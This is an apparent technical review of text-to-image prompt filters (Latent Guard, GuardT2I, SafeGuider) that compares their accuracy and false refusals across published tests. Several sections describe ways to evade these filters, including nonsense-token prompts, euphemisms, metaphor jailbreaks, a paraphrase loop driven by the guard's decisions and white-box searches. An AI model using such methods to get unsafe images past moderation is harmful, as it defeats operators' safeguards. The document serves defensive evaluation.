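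In a test that generated pictures from the prompts that passed, Latent Guard cut the share of unsafe pictures from 47.1% to 2.9% on Unsafe Diffusion and from 36.5% to 6.6% on I2P. These figures don't account for wrongly blocked requests.

### Training without the safe twins

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the AUROC scores for the 578 training concepts:

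| Version | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Latent Guard | 98.5% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| No cross-attention | 97.5% | 90.8% | 81.8% |
| No safe prompts in training | 92.2% | 60.7% | 58.7% |

When trained without safe prompts, the guard still handled explicit requests fairly well but was only slightly better than guessing on disguised ones. A likely reason is that the layer only had to distinguish one banned subject from another, which it could do largely by recognising the concept word. That stops working when a synonym or nonsense string replaces the word.

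The safe prompts reduced false alarms, and the guard also needed them to separate disguised attacks from harmless requests. A developer who retrains a filter on thousands of red-team attacks and no safe prompts could therefore get a filter that is poor even at detecting attacks.

The experiment removed all the safe prompts at once, including each concept's own twin and the twins of other concepts, so it does not show whether ordinary captions would have provided some of the same benefit. The way the loss works suggests that close twins help more, but testing this would require training a version on unrelated safe prompts.

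### Adding a concept or retraining the layer

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the list is incomplete. They kept the trained layer but removed concepts at random:

| Share of list kept | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P++ | CoPro explicit, training concepts | CoPro explicit, held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.4% | 70.1% | 86.8% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 86.1% | 80.9% |
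| 25% | 56.0% | 59.6% | 84.9% | 74.0% |
| 10% | 54.8% | 56.1% | 81.0% | 62.0% |

On CoPro's training concepts, Latent Guard did almost as well with a tenth of the list as with all of it. The layer seems to have learned a general difference between safe and unsafe prompts, which Liu and colleagues also saw when they plotted its embeddings. That helped much less with held-out concepts, and hardly at all with the outside datasets. A service using Latent Guard would therefore depend heavily on having a complete list. Part of the drop in performance with a shorter list may come from the threshold, since fewer concepts give fewer chances for a close match. The paper doesn't say whether Liu and colleagues reset the threshold.

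The table below compares the two kinds of update for different failures. The retraining column is a prediction based on Latent Guard's design, because Liu and colleagues never trained it on attack prompts.

| Failure | Adding a concept | Retraining the layer |
|---|---|---|
| The list lacks a subject | Usually enough | Slower, and needs new data |
| A euphemism gets through | Fixes that euphemism | Could help with similar ones |
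| A nonsense string gets through | Little use, since a search can find another | Could help if the encoder's output still carries the meaning |
| The guard blocks a harmless prompt | No help | Could help, with suitable safe twins |
| The encoder misses the meaning | No help | Little help, since the encoder is frozen |

Removing "dog" from the list would unblock the hot dog stand, but it would also unblock prompts for dogs. Retraining with "a dog on a beach" as the unsafe prompt and "a hot dog stand on a beach" as the paired safe prompt could teach the layer to distinguish the two, because the encoder's embedding of "dog" also reflects the words before it.

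Each added concept is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. Suppose each concept wrongly matches one harmless prompt in 10,000, and no two concepts match the same one. A list of 578 concepts would then block 5.8% of harmless prompts, and a list of 3,000 would block 30%. In practice the mistakes would overlap, so the rate would grow more slowly. Liu and colleagues found that checking lists of up to 3,000 concepts took at most 35 milliseconds, but they did not report false positive rates for those lists.

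Retraining takes little compute, since the original training took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Most of the work is collecting and labelling the prompts. More varied training data also helps, even if it contains no attacks. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of training concepts from 75 to 578, AUROC on adversarial prompts rose from 85.4% to 90.8%.

An operator who changes the generator's encoder has to retrain Latent Guard in any case. With the larger encoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 84.3% on explicit prompts and more sharply, from 82.9% to 70.2%, on adversarial prompts. Both encoders belong to the CLIP family, and the paper includes no tests with the other kinds of encoder that many newer generators use.

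### Later tests by other teams

Latent Guard was much less accurate in an outside test than the CoPro results suggest. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran it at its default threshold on 2,216 unsafe prompts from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark and 2,400 prompts adapted from harmless photo captions. It caught 37.3% of the unsafe prompts and blocked 3.8% of the harmless ones. It may have missed some unsafe prompts because of gaps in its concept list, since the benchmark includes company logos, cartoon characters and political figures, which fall outside CoPro's seven categories.

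*AEIOU* (2024), which presents a competing filter, tested Latent Guard on a large mix of prompts and found that it caught 50.2% of the unsafe ones and blocked 14.0% of the harmless ones. With the threshold set to block only 1% of harmless prompts, Latent Guard caught 16.9% of the unsafe ones. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026), which also presents a competing filter, found that Latent Guard blocked 16% of 30,000 everyday photo captions and caught 52% of a separate set of 5,000 unsafe prompts.

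Latent Guard's weak results help both papers' case, and AEIOU's filter had an advantage because it was trained on prompts from the same collections as the test. But the two sets of results are close, and Kim and colleagues, who weren't promoting a filter of their own, also found that Latent Guard missed most of the unsafe prompts. A filter that catches about half of the unsafe prompts and blocks one harmless prompt in seven is not accurate enough for a busy service.

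Latent Guard's results against SneakyPrompt, an automatic attack that replaces sensitive words, depend heavily on the test design. Liu and colleagues reported 80.6% accuracy. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, that requires detecting at least 61% of the unsafe ones. *AEIOU* reported a detection rate of only 24.3%. Liu and colleagues used the attack to replace the concept in CoPro sentences, which resemble the guard's training data. *AEIOU*'s harder test, which is closer to what an operator faces, used different prompts and kept only those for which the attack had succeeded.

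Kim and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite each prompt in five English dialects. In African American Vernacular English, Latent Guard's detection rate rose from 37.3% to 52.4%, but its false positive rate more than doubled, from 3.8% to 8.1%. Someone who writes in that dialect would therefore be wrongly refused more often for the same harmless requests. Adding concepts to the banned list can't fix this, because the subject of the prompt hasn't changed. However, Kim and colleagues removed a similar gap in another filter by retraining it on equal amounts of each dialect.

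CoPro's labels are another weakness because they are based on the text of the prompts rather than on the pictures generated from them. The *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) generated ten pictures from each of CoPro's unsafe prompts and judged only 21% of the pictures unsafe. Only 56% of the prompts produced even one unsafe picture. Liu and colleagues had found a similar share, 23%, with different judges. Latent Guard therefore learns to block subjects whether or not the generator would draw them objectionably. This suits an operator who wants to ban a subject completely, but it causes unnecessary refusals for one who objects only to certain pictures of it.

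The Wukong test then measured how well Latent Guard could predict unsafe pictures. Its AUROC was 74% on CoPro and 62% on I2P. On three sets of attack prompts it was between 35% and 38%, which is worse than guessing. These figures may be lower than a proper AUROC would be. On CoPro and I2P, the reported AUROC equals Latent Guard's recall to four decimal places, which would happen if the test used the guard's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores and averaged recall over safe and unsafe cases.

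### Attacks aimed at the guard

The attacks in Liu and colleagues' tests all targeted the text encoder by searching for strings that it would treat like a banned word, and none targeted the trained layer. Latent Guard should do well against such attacks because it uses the same encoder. An adaptive attacker would look for a prompt that still produces the banned picture but is far enough from every concept on the list to pass. Liu and colleagues warned that publishing the guard would make this easier, and released the code and trained weights in September 2024.

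*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* later tested a simple adaptive attack that uses only the guard's decisions. A program paraphrases an unsafe prompt, submits it to the guard, and uses the result to guide the next paraphrase. The attack got 94% to 97% of prompts from two collections past Latent Guard. The guard already missed 48% of one collection and 65% of the other without paraphrasing, so the attack accounts for only part of that success rate. The test also counted every prompt that passed the guard as a success, regardless of the picture it produced.

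Paraphrases like these, each paired with a similar but safe prompt, are well suited to retraining the layer. None of these later tests of Latent Guard tried this. In *AlignGuard*, a follow-up by the original team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a new version of CoPro with images as well as prompts, but used it to train the image generator to avoid unsafe content.

The closest experiment is on AEIOU's own filter, which also works from a frozen text encoder. In *AEIOU*, an attacker with full knowledge of that filter produced unsafe pictures for 28 of 100 target prompts, according to human judges. After the filter was retrained on 25 successful attack prompts, each with 50 times the normal weight, the number fell to 6. That is a large gain from little data, but the retrained filter was tested with the same attack method that had supplied the 25 prompts. *AEIOU* also doesn't report how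 many harmless requests the retrained filter blocks, a serious omission when 25 unusual prompts are weighted so heavily.

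## GuardT2I: translating the generator's reading of a prompt back into words

Latent Guard can only block subjects that resemble something on its list. GuardT2I starts from the same kind of embedding but turns it back into an English sentence, so the operator can check what the generator is about to draw as well as what the user typed. Yang and colleagues built it in 2024 without training it on attack prompts, and they credit this training approach for its performance on unfamiliar attacks. If they are right, operators could skip much of the work of collecting and labelling red-team data.

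### From embedding to sentence

When a prompt arrives, the generator's text encoder computes an embedding as usual. GuardT2I gives a copy to a language model, which writes the sentence most likely to have that embedding. This sentence is a read-back of the prompt, and it goes through two checks:

1. If the read-back contains any entry from a list of 25 banned terms, the service stops the request.
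2. Otherwise, another model compares the read-back with the original prompt, and the service stops the request if the two are not similar enough.

Here is how this might work for the service that bans pictures of dogs. The read-backs are invented.

| Prompt | Read-back | Banned word in read-back? | Similar to the prompt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kite on a beach | A kite on the beach | No | Yes | Allowed |
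| A dog on a beach | A dog on the beach | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Vexlo prandit on a beach | A dog on the beach | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Man's best friend chasing a stick | Man's best friend chasing a stick | No | Yes | Allowed |

The nonsense-token prompt fails both checks, so GuardT2I would block it even if "dog" were missing from the list. The euphemism passes both because it is ordinary English and GuardT2I translates it back unchanged.

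For the second check, Yang and colleagues use Sentence-BERT, an existing model that computes one embedding for each sentence, to measure the cosine similarity between the original prompt and GuardT2I's reconstruction of it. In the paper's examples, five normal prompts score between 0.90 and 1.00, and seven attack prompts score between 0.01 and 0.37. GuardT2I reproduced a caption about a teddy bear in a birthday hat word for word.

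The translation and both checks finish while the generator is still working, so harmless prompts take no longer than before. If a check fails, the service can stop the generator early.

### Learning to write captions

The translator is an existing language model with 24 layers. Yang and colleagues added cross-attention to each layer, so that the embedding can influence every word the model writes. They then fine-tuned it on 10 million captions, chosen at random from a collection of 600 million captions for pictures on the web. The text encoder turned each caption into an embedding, and the model learned to recover the caption from it by reducing this loss:

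loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₀, …, yₜ₋₁; e)

Here e is the embedding, yₜ is the caption's token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token. A token with probability 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. At each training step, the model receives the caption's true earlier tokens instead of its own predictions, so an early mistake doesn't affect the predictions that follow.

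The training captions don't need labels, because each caption is its own correct answer. But they have to be unfiltered, because a model trained only on clean captions would have trouble naming the forbidden subject an attacker had hidden in a prompt.

Training on ordinary captions also explains why the model translates nonsense prompts into ordinary sentences. A made-up string almost never appears in a caption, so the model gives it a very low probability. The most likely output is an ordinary caption with an embedding similar to the prompt's. The attacker has searched for a string whose embedding resembles that of a forbidden request. The closer the two embeddings are, the more clearly the model's translation should differ from what the attacker typed.

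### Results on six sets of attack prompts

Yang and colleagues compared GuardT2I with five text moderation tools, including OpenAI's, on six test sets. Two of the sets come from I2P, the collection of human-written prompts, and automatic searches produced the other four.

| Attack prompts | GuardT2I, AUROC | OpenAI, AUROC | GuardT2I, FPR@TPR95 | OpenAI, FPR@TPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.86% | 98.50% | 6.50% | 4.40% |
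| MMA-Diffusion | 98.86% | 73.02% | 6.59% | 40.20% |
| I2P, sexual prompts only | 93.05% | 91.93% | 25.50% | 35.50% |
| I2P, all subjects | 92.56% | 84.60% | 34.96% | 59.09% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.91% | 99.35% | 0.35% | 0.70% |
| P4D | 98.36% | 95.68% | 41.67% | 25.42% |
| Average | 96.77% | 90.51% | 19.26% | 27.55% |

The averages come from the six rows. The paper's text gives 98.36% as GuardT2I's average AUROC, but that is its score on P4D alone. The paper's table also lists OpenAI's average as 91.51%, a point higher than the average of its six scores.

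GuardT2I's AUROC is high on every set, while OpenAI's tool drops from 98.50% on SneakyPrompt to 73.02% on MMA-Diffusion. GuardT2I's false positive rate varies much more than its AUROC. To catch 95% of the attacks, it would have to block 0.35% of harmless prompts for Ring-A-Bell but 41.67% for P4D, where OpenAI's tool does considerably better.

GuardT2I's two P4D figures are also hard to reconcile. If the guard must block 41.67% of harmless prompts to catch 95% of attacks, its AUROC can be at most about 97.9%, unless many prompts have tied scores. The reported AUROC is 98.36%, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. Without P4D, the average false positive rate would be 14.8%.

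### The mismatch does most of the work

One might expect the read-backs to expose attackers by naming what they want. Yang and colleagues tested each check separately on four of the sets, and this turned out to be a small part of it:

| Attack prompts | Similarity alone, AUROC | Word list alone, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.39% | 53.30% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 97.17% | 80.20% |
| I2P, sexual prompts only | 91.42% | 53.25% |
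| I2P, all subjects | 92.41% | 51.85% |
| Average | 94.60% | 59.65% |

Using both checks raises the average to 95.58%, about one point above similarity alone. A word list gives only a yes or no, so its AUROC is (TPR + 100% − FPR) / 2. Its score of 53.30% on SneakyPrompt therefore means that it flagged only 6.6 percentage points more of the attacks than of the harmless prompts. On MMA-Diffusion the difference was about 60 points. So for most attacks, the read-back differed from the prompt but did not contain a banned word.

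GuardT2I mainly detects prompts that translate badly, so it can miss unsafe prompts and block harmless ones. The paper's failure cases include both errors. A prompt for a fake news photo of a politician in jail passed because its translation was close to the original, with a similarity of 0.74. A harmless prompt for a picture containing the name of an Indian language scored 0.69 and failed because the translator garbled the rare words. Yang and colleagues consider such false alarms less harmful because the generator is unlikely to draw those prompts well anyway. But users would still get a refusal instead of a flawed picture, and these refusals would mostly affect people who use uncommon names and terms.

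The high similarity scores on I2P are surprising, since people wrote those prompts in more or less readable English. Style could partly explain the scores. I2P prompts come from real users of image generators, who often add artists' names and camera terms, whereas the normal prompts that the paper gives as examples are plain captions like the ones the translator trained on. A test that compares unsafe prompts in one style with harmless captions in another would partly measure style. Ruling this out would require harmless prompts from the same kind of users.

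### What the false positives cost

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1% of them unsafe. At 95% detection and a false positive rate of 19.26%, GuardT2I catches 9,500 of the 10,000 unsafe prompts and blocks about 190,700 of the 990,000 harmless ones. That is about 20 harmless prompts blocked for every unsafe one caught. Few services could accept refusing almost one in five harmless prompts, although Yang and colleagues describe the guard as harmless to normal prompts.

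The calculation assumes that the harmless prompts on the service resemble those in the test. If users write more unusual prompts, wrong refusals rise. The calculation also averages rates from different thresholds, but a service runs at one threshold for all attacks, so an operator can't choose the average. If the harmless prompts were the same in every test, an operator who wanted to catch 95% of each attack set would have to use the threshold for P4D, and would block about 412,500 harmless prompts.

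A stricter limit on false positives is more realistic. When Yang and colleagues set the threshold to block 5% of harmless prompts, an average of 11.7% of the attack prompts in five of the sets still produced an unsafe picture. The rate was highest for the human-written sexual prompts, at 26.4%. In the example, this threshold would block 49,500 harmless prompts, about a quarter as many as before.

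### Later tests

Other teams have found GuardT2I considerably weaker. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, measured its detection rate at a 5% false positive rate, and *AEIOU* tested it at a threshold that blocked 7.8% of harmless photo captions. Both papers present competing guards. The first column of figures repeats the original results, which use a different measure.

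| Attack prompts | Original paper: FPR needed to catch 95% | *AEIOU*: caught at 7.8% FPR | Li and colleagues: caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity in the last column | 0.35% | 100% | 84.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 6.59% | 83.7% | 56.2% |
| SneakyPrompt | 6.50% | 88.4% | Not tested |
| P4D | 41.67% | 85.7% | 48.4% |
| I2P, nudity in the last column | 34.96% | 59% to 62% | 50.3% |

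Li and colleagues' figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and don't match the original results well. On Ring-A-Bell, for instance, the original paper reports 95% detection with almost no false alarms. The prompts may differ even when the sets have the same name, because researchers often rerun an attack to generate their own. Using a different set of harmless prompts also changes the threshold.

Li and colleagues found that GuardT2I detected only 24.9% of violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell and 17.3% from I2P. A likely reason is that its banned words are almost all sexual, so an openly violent prompt in plain English can come back unchanged and pass both checks. But this doesn't explain the Ring-A-Bell result, since those prompts consist largely of made-up strings that should translate badly. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which reports an AUROC above 90% for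 each of five themes in I2P.

Across all its test prompts, *AEIOU* reported an AUROC of 91.6% for GuardT2I and 86.2% for OpenAI's tool, the same ranking as in the original paper. The ranking reversed at a strict threshold that blocked only 1% of harmless prompts, where OpenAI's tool caught 49.7% of the unsafe prompts and GuardT2I caught 34.9%.

These results give a more sober version of the million-prompt example:

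| Result used | Unsafe prompts caught, of 10,000 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 990,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 95% detection | 9,500 | 190,700 |
| *AEIOU*, threshold tuned on its training data | 7,100 | 77,100 |
| Li and colleagues, average of nudity and violence | 4,000 | 49,500 |
| *AEIOU*, strict threshold | 3,500 | 9,900 |

Li and colleagues also ran GuardT2I on 1,600 harmless prompts that look unsafe, taken from the *OVERT* (2025) benchmark. GuardT2I wrongly blocked 32.5% of them with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 26.1% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Latent Guard blocked 16.4% and 14.2%.

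OVERT is deliberately difficult. A language model wrote the prompts and filtered out the harmful ones, and OVERT's developers then used another model's refusals to find prompts that were likely to be refused. People who reviewed a sample judged more than 92% of the prompts in every category harmless, so a few of GuardT2I's refusals may have been correct. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, so 32.5% is not an estimate of the overall refusal rate. But the result suggests that the guard's errors would mostly affect users with legitimate requests on sensitive subjects.

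### An attacker who knows the guard

Yang and colleagues also attacked GuardT2I with full knowledge of how it works. They adapted MMA-Diffusion to search for prompts that would steer the generator toward an unsafe picture and also stay close to their own read-back. They ran the search on 100 unsafe target prompts, with six different balances between the two goals. The rows below run from the least to the most emphasis on fooling the guard:

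| Passed the guard | Unsafe pictures among those that passed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 36.0% | 12% |
| 47% | 25.5% | 12% |
| 51% | 25.5% | 13% |
| 62% | 25.8% | 16% |
| 70% | 18.8% | 13% |
| 71% | 12.7% | 9% |

Up to 71% of the prompts passed, but no more than 16% also produced an unsafe picture, and these pictures tended to be of poor quality. By comparison, the original MMA-Diffusion attack succeeded more than 85% of the time against Stable Diffusion's own image checker.

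Yang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims. The prompt's embedding must have a forbidden meaning to steer the generator, so the text decoded from it will tend to describe something forbidden. The prompt must also resemble that decoded text to pass the guard, which pushes it toward the explicit wording the attacker wanted to avoid. Moving the prompt away from the forbidden meaning makes it more likely to pass but less useful to the attacker.

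The table fits this account, since the share of unsafe pictures mostly falls as more prompts pass. Attacks could succeed more than 16% of the time, though. With only 100 target prompts, the true rate for that setting could plausibly be from about 10% to 24%. Doubling the search length raised the best result to 24%, and the paper gives no evidence that longer searches would stop helping. The test also counted a picture as unsafe only if Stable Diffusion's checker flagged it, and that checker misses many unsafe pictures.

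A bigger problem is that the conflict mainly affects attackers who use nonsense strings. It doesn't affect those who write fluent euphemisms, or openly worded prompts on subjects the word list doesn't cover, because the prompt and the read-back can agree while the picture is still unsafe.

*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tests this. It ran seven attack methods against GuardT2I, using 400 target prompts about sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content. The paper's own method, which writes fluent prompts, got 91% past the guard, and 82% both passed and produced an unsafe picture. About nine in ten of the prompts that passed therefore produced an unsafe picture, compared with about one in four in the best setting of the earlier test. Three other methods that write natural language succeeded 16%, 65% and 66% of the time.

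The two tests used different judges and subjects, so fluency does not explain all of the gap. Three methods that rely on made-up strings also succeeded 15% to 64% of the time, more than the conflict of aims would suggest. Still, the fluent prompts could get past the guard without losing much of their effect. The argument seems sound for nonsense strings that an attacker has to make resemble their translation, but it has little bearing on well-written disguised prompts.

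### Does a guard need attack prompts?

Yang and colleagues object that a conventional classifier needs many carefully labelled examples and learns a boundary that suits those examples, so a new kind of attack or a newly banned subject may fall on the wrong side. Retraining can move the boundary, but only after someone has found and labelled the new prompts. GuardT2I learns what normal translation looks like, so in principle it can flag an attack that nobody has seen before. *SafeGuider* (2025) takes the more conventional approach of scoring the embedding directly, using the position that marks the end of the prompt.

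The drop in the performance of OpenAI's tool supports only part of this argument. It shows that a general text classifier can fail badly on an unfamiliar attack. But the comparison used existing tools without retraining them, so the same classifier might not fail after training on similar attacks.

*AEIOU* offers a cleaner comparison because it trained a filter both with and without attack prompts. The version trained with them caught 98.33% of unsafe prompts and blocked 0.85% of harmless ones, compared with 98.29% and 0.87% for the version trained without them. The version trained without attack prompts also caught at least 98% on the five sets of automatically generated attacks. It was still trained on labeled ordinary unsafe prompts, some from the same collections as the test, so the result supports training without attacks but not training without labels.

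The guard that Li and colleagues propose is further evidence that a lack of attack data is probably not GuardT2I's main weakness. It examines the generator's internal activity during the first 15 of 50 steps and compares the activity with and without the prompt. They trained it on 144 examples of each banned concept and 256 harmless examples, with no attack prompts, yet it caught 94.9% of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 40.0% for GuardT2I. The newer guard's drawback is that the generator has to run almost a third of its steps before the service can refuse a prompt.

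Attack prompts seem to improve a filter most when they have already beaten it. The developers of AEIOU had trained its standard filter on ordinary attack prompts, but it became much harder to beat with an adaptive attack after they added 25 successful prompts from that attack. An operator with a limited labelling budget would probably gain more from labelling a few successful attacks on its current filter than from labelling thousands of published prompts.

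### Updating GuardT2I without retraining

An operator can change the word list at any time, as with Liu and colleagues' concept list. For the fake news photo, Yang and colleagues suggest adding the politician's name. That would block the prompt, but also every harmless portrait or cartoon of the same person. Adding violent terms could improve the poor results on violence, but would also block harmless requests for pictures of historical battles or film scenes.

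The similarity threshold is just as easy to change. An operator can choose an acceptable false positive rate and set the threshold using only harmless prompts. The similarity model is a separate component, so a developer can replace it without changing the translator.

The read-backs can guide these changes. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggest using them to improve the word list, study attackers' tactics, audit decisions and explain refusals to users. Explaining refusals this way is risky because an attacker who sees the read-back also learns how to adjust the next prompt.

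Changing the text encoder takes more computing. The translator is trained on the embeddings of one encoder, so a generator with a different encoder needs a new translator. The original training took about 768 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards, or 32 days on a single card, compared with about half an hour for Latent Guard.

Red-team prompts could also help to retrain the translator, but adding them to the captions in the usual way would probably backfire, because the model would learn to reproduce each nonsense string from its embedding and the read-back would match the prompt. A developer could instead pair the embedding of "vexlo prandit on a beach" with the sentence "a dog on a beach", so that the model learns to describe what the generator draws. Each attack would need a correct description of its picture, which takes more work than a label of "safe" or "unsafe". Yang and colleagues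 propose learning from the guard's failures over time, but they report no experiment testing this.

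## Prompt classifiers trained on attack prompts

GuardT2I was deliberately trained without attack prompts, while SafeGuider, a filter from 2025, was trained on more than 10,000 of them. Both filters use the generator's own embedding of the prompt, but SafeGuider scores it directly instead of translating it back into words. SafeGuider's reported error rates are far lower than GuardT2I's. The reason is hard to establish because SafeGuider differs from most of its competitors in training data, input and threshold at the same time.

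### Reading the end of the prompt

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 marks the end of every prompt with an end-of-sequence token. It outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, one of which corresponds to this token. *SafeGuider* is based on the finding that this one vector represents the meaning of the whole prompt.

The evidence comes from attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from others. In 2,000 harmless photo captions and in the attack prompts of P4D, the end token always drew on the other tokens more heavily than any other token did. In the paper's measurements, the share of attention on meaningful words, such as "man" and "umbrella", barely rises between the early and later layers, from 81.3% to 82.1% for the captions and from 74.7% to 75.2% for the attacks. The paper nevertheless describes a shift from even attention in the early layers to attention on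 meaningful words in the later ones.

The main finding is convincing but not very surprising. In this encoder, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the token at the end can draw on the whole prompt. The encoder's developers also trained it to match captions with pictures using this position. A filter that uses only this position can be smaller, because it takes 768 numbers as input instead of 59,136.

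The paper then measures the distance between the end-token embeddings of different kinds of prompt, where 0 means that two groups look the same. Harmless captions were 0.496 from obfuscated prompts and 0.993 from nonsense-token prompts. The two kinds of attack were 1.000 apart, so they resemble each other no more than they resemble harmless text. A filter trained on only one kind of attack might miss the other, which is a good reason to train on both.

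### The network and its training data

SafeGuider's filter is a neural network with three layers. It reduces the 768 numbers step by step to a safety score p between 0 and 1, and treats a prompt as unsafe if the score is 0.5 or lower. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −(1/N₁) Σ log p − (1/N₂) Σ log(1 − p)

The first sum covers the N₁ harmless prompts and the second covers the N₂ attack prompts. An attack prompt adds 0.11 to its sum if its score is 0.1, and 2.30 if its score is 0.9. The loss averages each group separately, so both groups have equal weight even if one is larger.

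The harmless examples are 9,275 image captions from the web. The attacks are 8,585 obfuscated prompts from a dataset released with *ART* and 2,000 nonsense-token prompts from MMA-Diffusion. The developers trained on about 80% of these 19,860 prompts and tested on the rest.

They used four other attack collections only for testing. *SafeGuider* classes I2P and SneakyPrompt as obfuscated, while Ring-A-Bell and P4D rely on nonsense tokens. These sets are fairly small. The reported percentages are consistent with 931 sexual prompts from I2P, 243 from Ring-A-Bell and 218 prompts from P4D.

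### Familiar and held-out attacks

The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each filter missed. The paper calls this the attack success rate, but for prompt filters it is only a bypass rate. "Familiar" means that SafeGuider trained on other prompts from the same collection.

| Attack prompts | For SafeGuider | SafeGuider | GuardT2I | NSFW text classifier | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
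| ART, sexual | Familiar | 2.05% | 26.33% | 37.88% | 83.02% | 96.87% |
| ART, other subjects | Familiar | 1.34% | 31.24% | 37.00% | 78.56% | 99.16% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Familiar | 1.12% | 17.70% | 3.37% | 15.45% | 30.34% |
| I2P, sexual | Held out | 5.48% | 25.46% | 25.00% | 82.00% | 91.00% |
| I2P, other subjects | Held out | 1.40% | 33.68% | 47.71% | 85.23% | 97.41% |
| SneakyPrompt | Held out | 2.78% | 6.50% | 6.67% | 19.00% | 33.00% |
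| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | Held out | 0.01% | 0.82% | 1.65% | 2.06% | 25.93% |
| Ring-A-Bell, other subjects | Held out | 0.01% | 2.27% | 0.01% | 2.73% | 82.77% |
| P4D | Held out | 0.46% | 11.01% | 14.68% | 35.32% | 70.18% |

The paper's summary gives SafeGuider's miss rates as 1.34% to 5.48% for obfuscated prompts and 0.01% to 1.12% for nonsense-token prompts, but both ranges mix familiar and held-out collections. On held-out attacks alone, the ranges are 1.40% to 5.48% and 0.01% to 0.46%, so excluding the familiar collections makes almost no difference. The 0.01% presumably stands for zero, since a miss rate that low would require a set of 10,000 prompts.

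The comparison with commercial tools needs more care. The summary gives their range as 2.06% to 99.16%, but the worst figure comes from ART's prompts. ART includes only prompts that had already gotten past text detectors, so almost any text tool will do badly on them.

The I2P results have a different problem because many of the prompts do little harm. In *SafeGuider*'s own test of Stable Diffusion 2.1 without a filter, only 60.26% of the attempts with sexual I2P prompts succeeded. Letting some of these prompts through is therefore not always wrong. SafeGuider stops 94.5% of them, so it must be stopping many that would have produced an acceptable picture.

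The held-out attacks also closely resemble the ones SafeGuider trained on. I2P and ART both took prompts from public galleries of generated images. Ring-A-Bell, P4D and MMA-Diffusion all search for text that the encoder places near unsafe content. None of the sets contains metaphorical prompts written by language models, which got past a text classifier most easily in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The results show that SafeGuider recognises more than the exact attacks it trained on, but not how well it handles a fundamentally different kind.

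### How many harmless prompts each filter blocked

The same test included harmless captions from two collections. SafeGuider trained on captions from the first one but not the second.

| Filter | Web captions | Photo captions |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider | 0.70% | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Microsoft | 2.00% | 0.15% |
| NSFW text classifier | 29.40% | 35.13% |
| GuardT2I | 72.83% | 47.66% |

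GuardT2I blocked about half of the photo captions and nearly three-quarters of the web captions, more than in any of the tests described earlier. This is most likely because SafeGuider used a threshold or set-up that didn't suit GuardT2I. Its figures for GuardT2I are therefore a poor guide to how a well-adjusted version would perform.

OpenAI's tool had the opposite problem. It caught only about 3% of ART's sexual prompts, but also blocked only 1% of the captions.

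SafeGuider still performs best, because it has the lowest miss rate on every set and no competitor has a lower false positive rate. A different threshold can't explain an advantage on both kinds of error.

For the service with a million prompts, 1% of them unsafe, SafeGuider would catch about 9,450 of the 10,000 unsafe prompts if it missed them at the same rate as sexual I2P prompts. It would wrongly flag between 1,500 and 6,900 of the 990,000 harmless prompts, far fewer than GuardT2I would while catching a similar number of unsafe ones.

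But the test shares a weakness with GuardT2I's. SafeGuider's harmless prompts, in both training and testing, are mostly captions, while many I2P and ART prompts are written in the style people use with image generators. The network could score well by learning to tell the two styles apart, but it would then also flag harmless prompts like "a castle at dusk, oil painting, highly detailed". The harmless training set includes a few difficult cases, such as bridesmaids' dresses in "nude tones" and a medical exercise about gunshot wounds. SafeGuider reports no separate false positive rate for these or for ordinary user prompts, so the 0.15% is hard to trust as a forecast for a live service.

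### Rewriting a prompt instead of refusing it

SafeGuider edits the prompts it flags instead of refusing them. It removes each token in turn to see how much the safety score improves, then tries removing combinations of the most harmful tokens. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose end-token embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original's. If dogs were banned, SafeGuider might remove "dog" and "chasing" from "a dog chasing a kite on a beach", and the user would get an image of a kite on a beach.

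Users whose prompts are wrongly flagged therefore get a slightly altered picture, which explains the paper's report that 100% of harmless prompts produced an image. Rewriting is somewhat less safe than simple blocking, however. Blocking would have let through 5.48% of the sexual I2P prompts, while rewriting reduced the amount of nudity that NudeNet detected by 83.33%, leaving about a sixth of it. Rewriting also added an average of about 12 seconds per prompt to an image generation time of about 65 seconds.

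A service could reserve rewriting for doubtful cases. *InGuard* (2026) blocks the worst prompts, rewrites risky ones and lets the rest through. It also checks the unfinished picture inside the generator. On five recent open models, it reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% and disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a guard outside the generator.

### A search that may have stalled

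None of the attacks in the main comparison was adaptive. In a separate test on the P4D prompts, *SafeGuider* tests its filter against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Adding extra end-of-sequence tokens to a prompt did not help the attacker. Searching for prompts that would pass the filter and still produce an unsafe picture succeeded at most 1.84% of the time (about four of the 218 prompts). In the comparable test of GuardT2I, the highest success rate was 24%.

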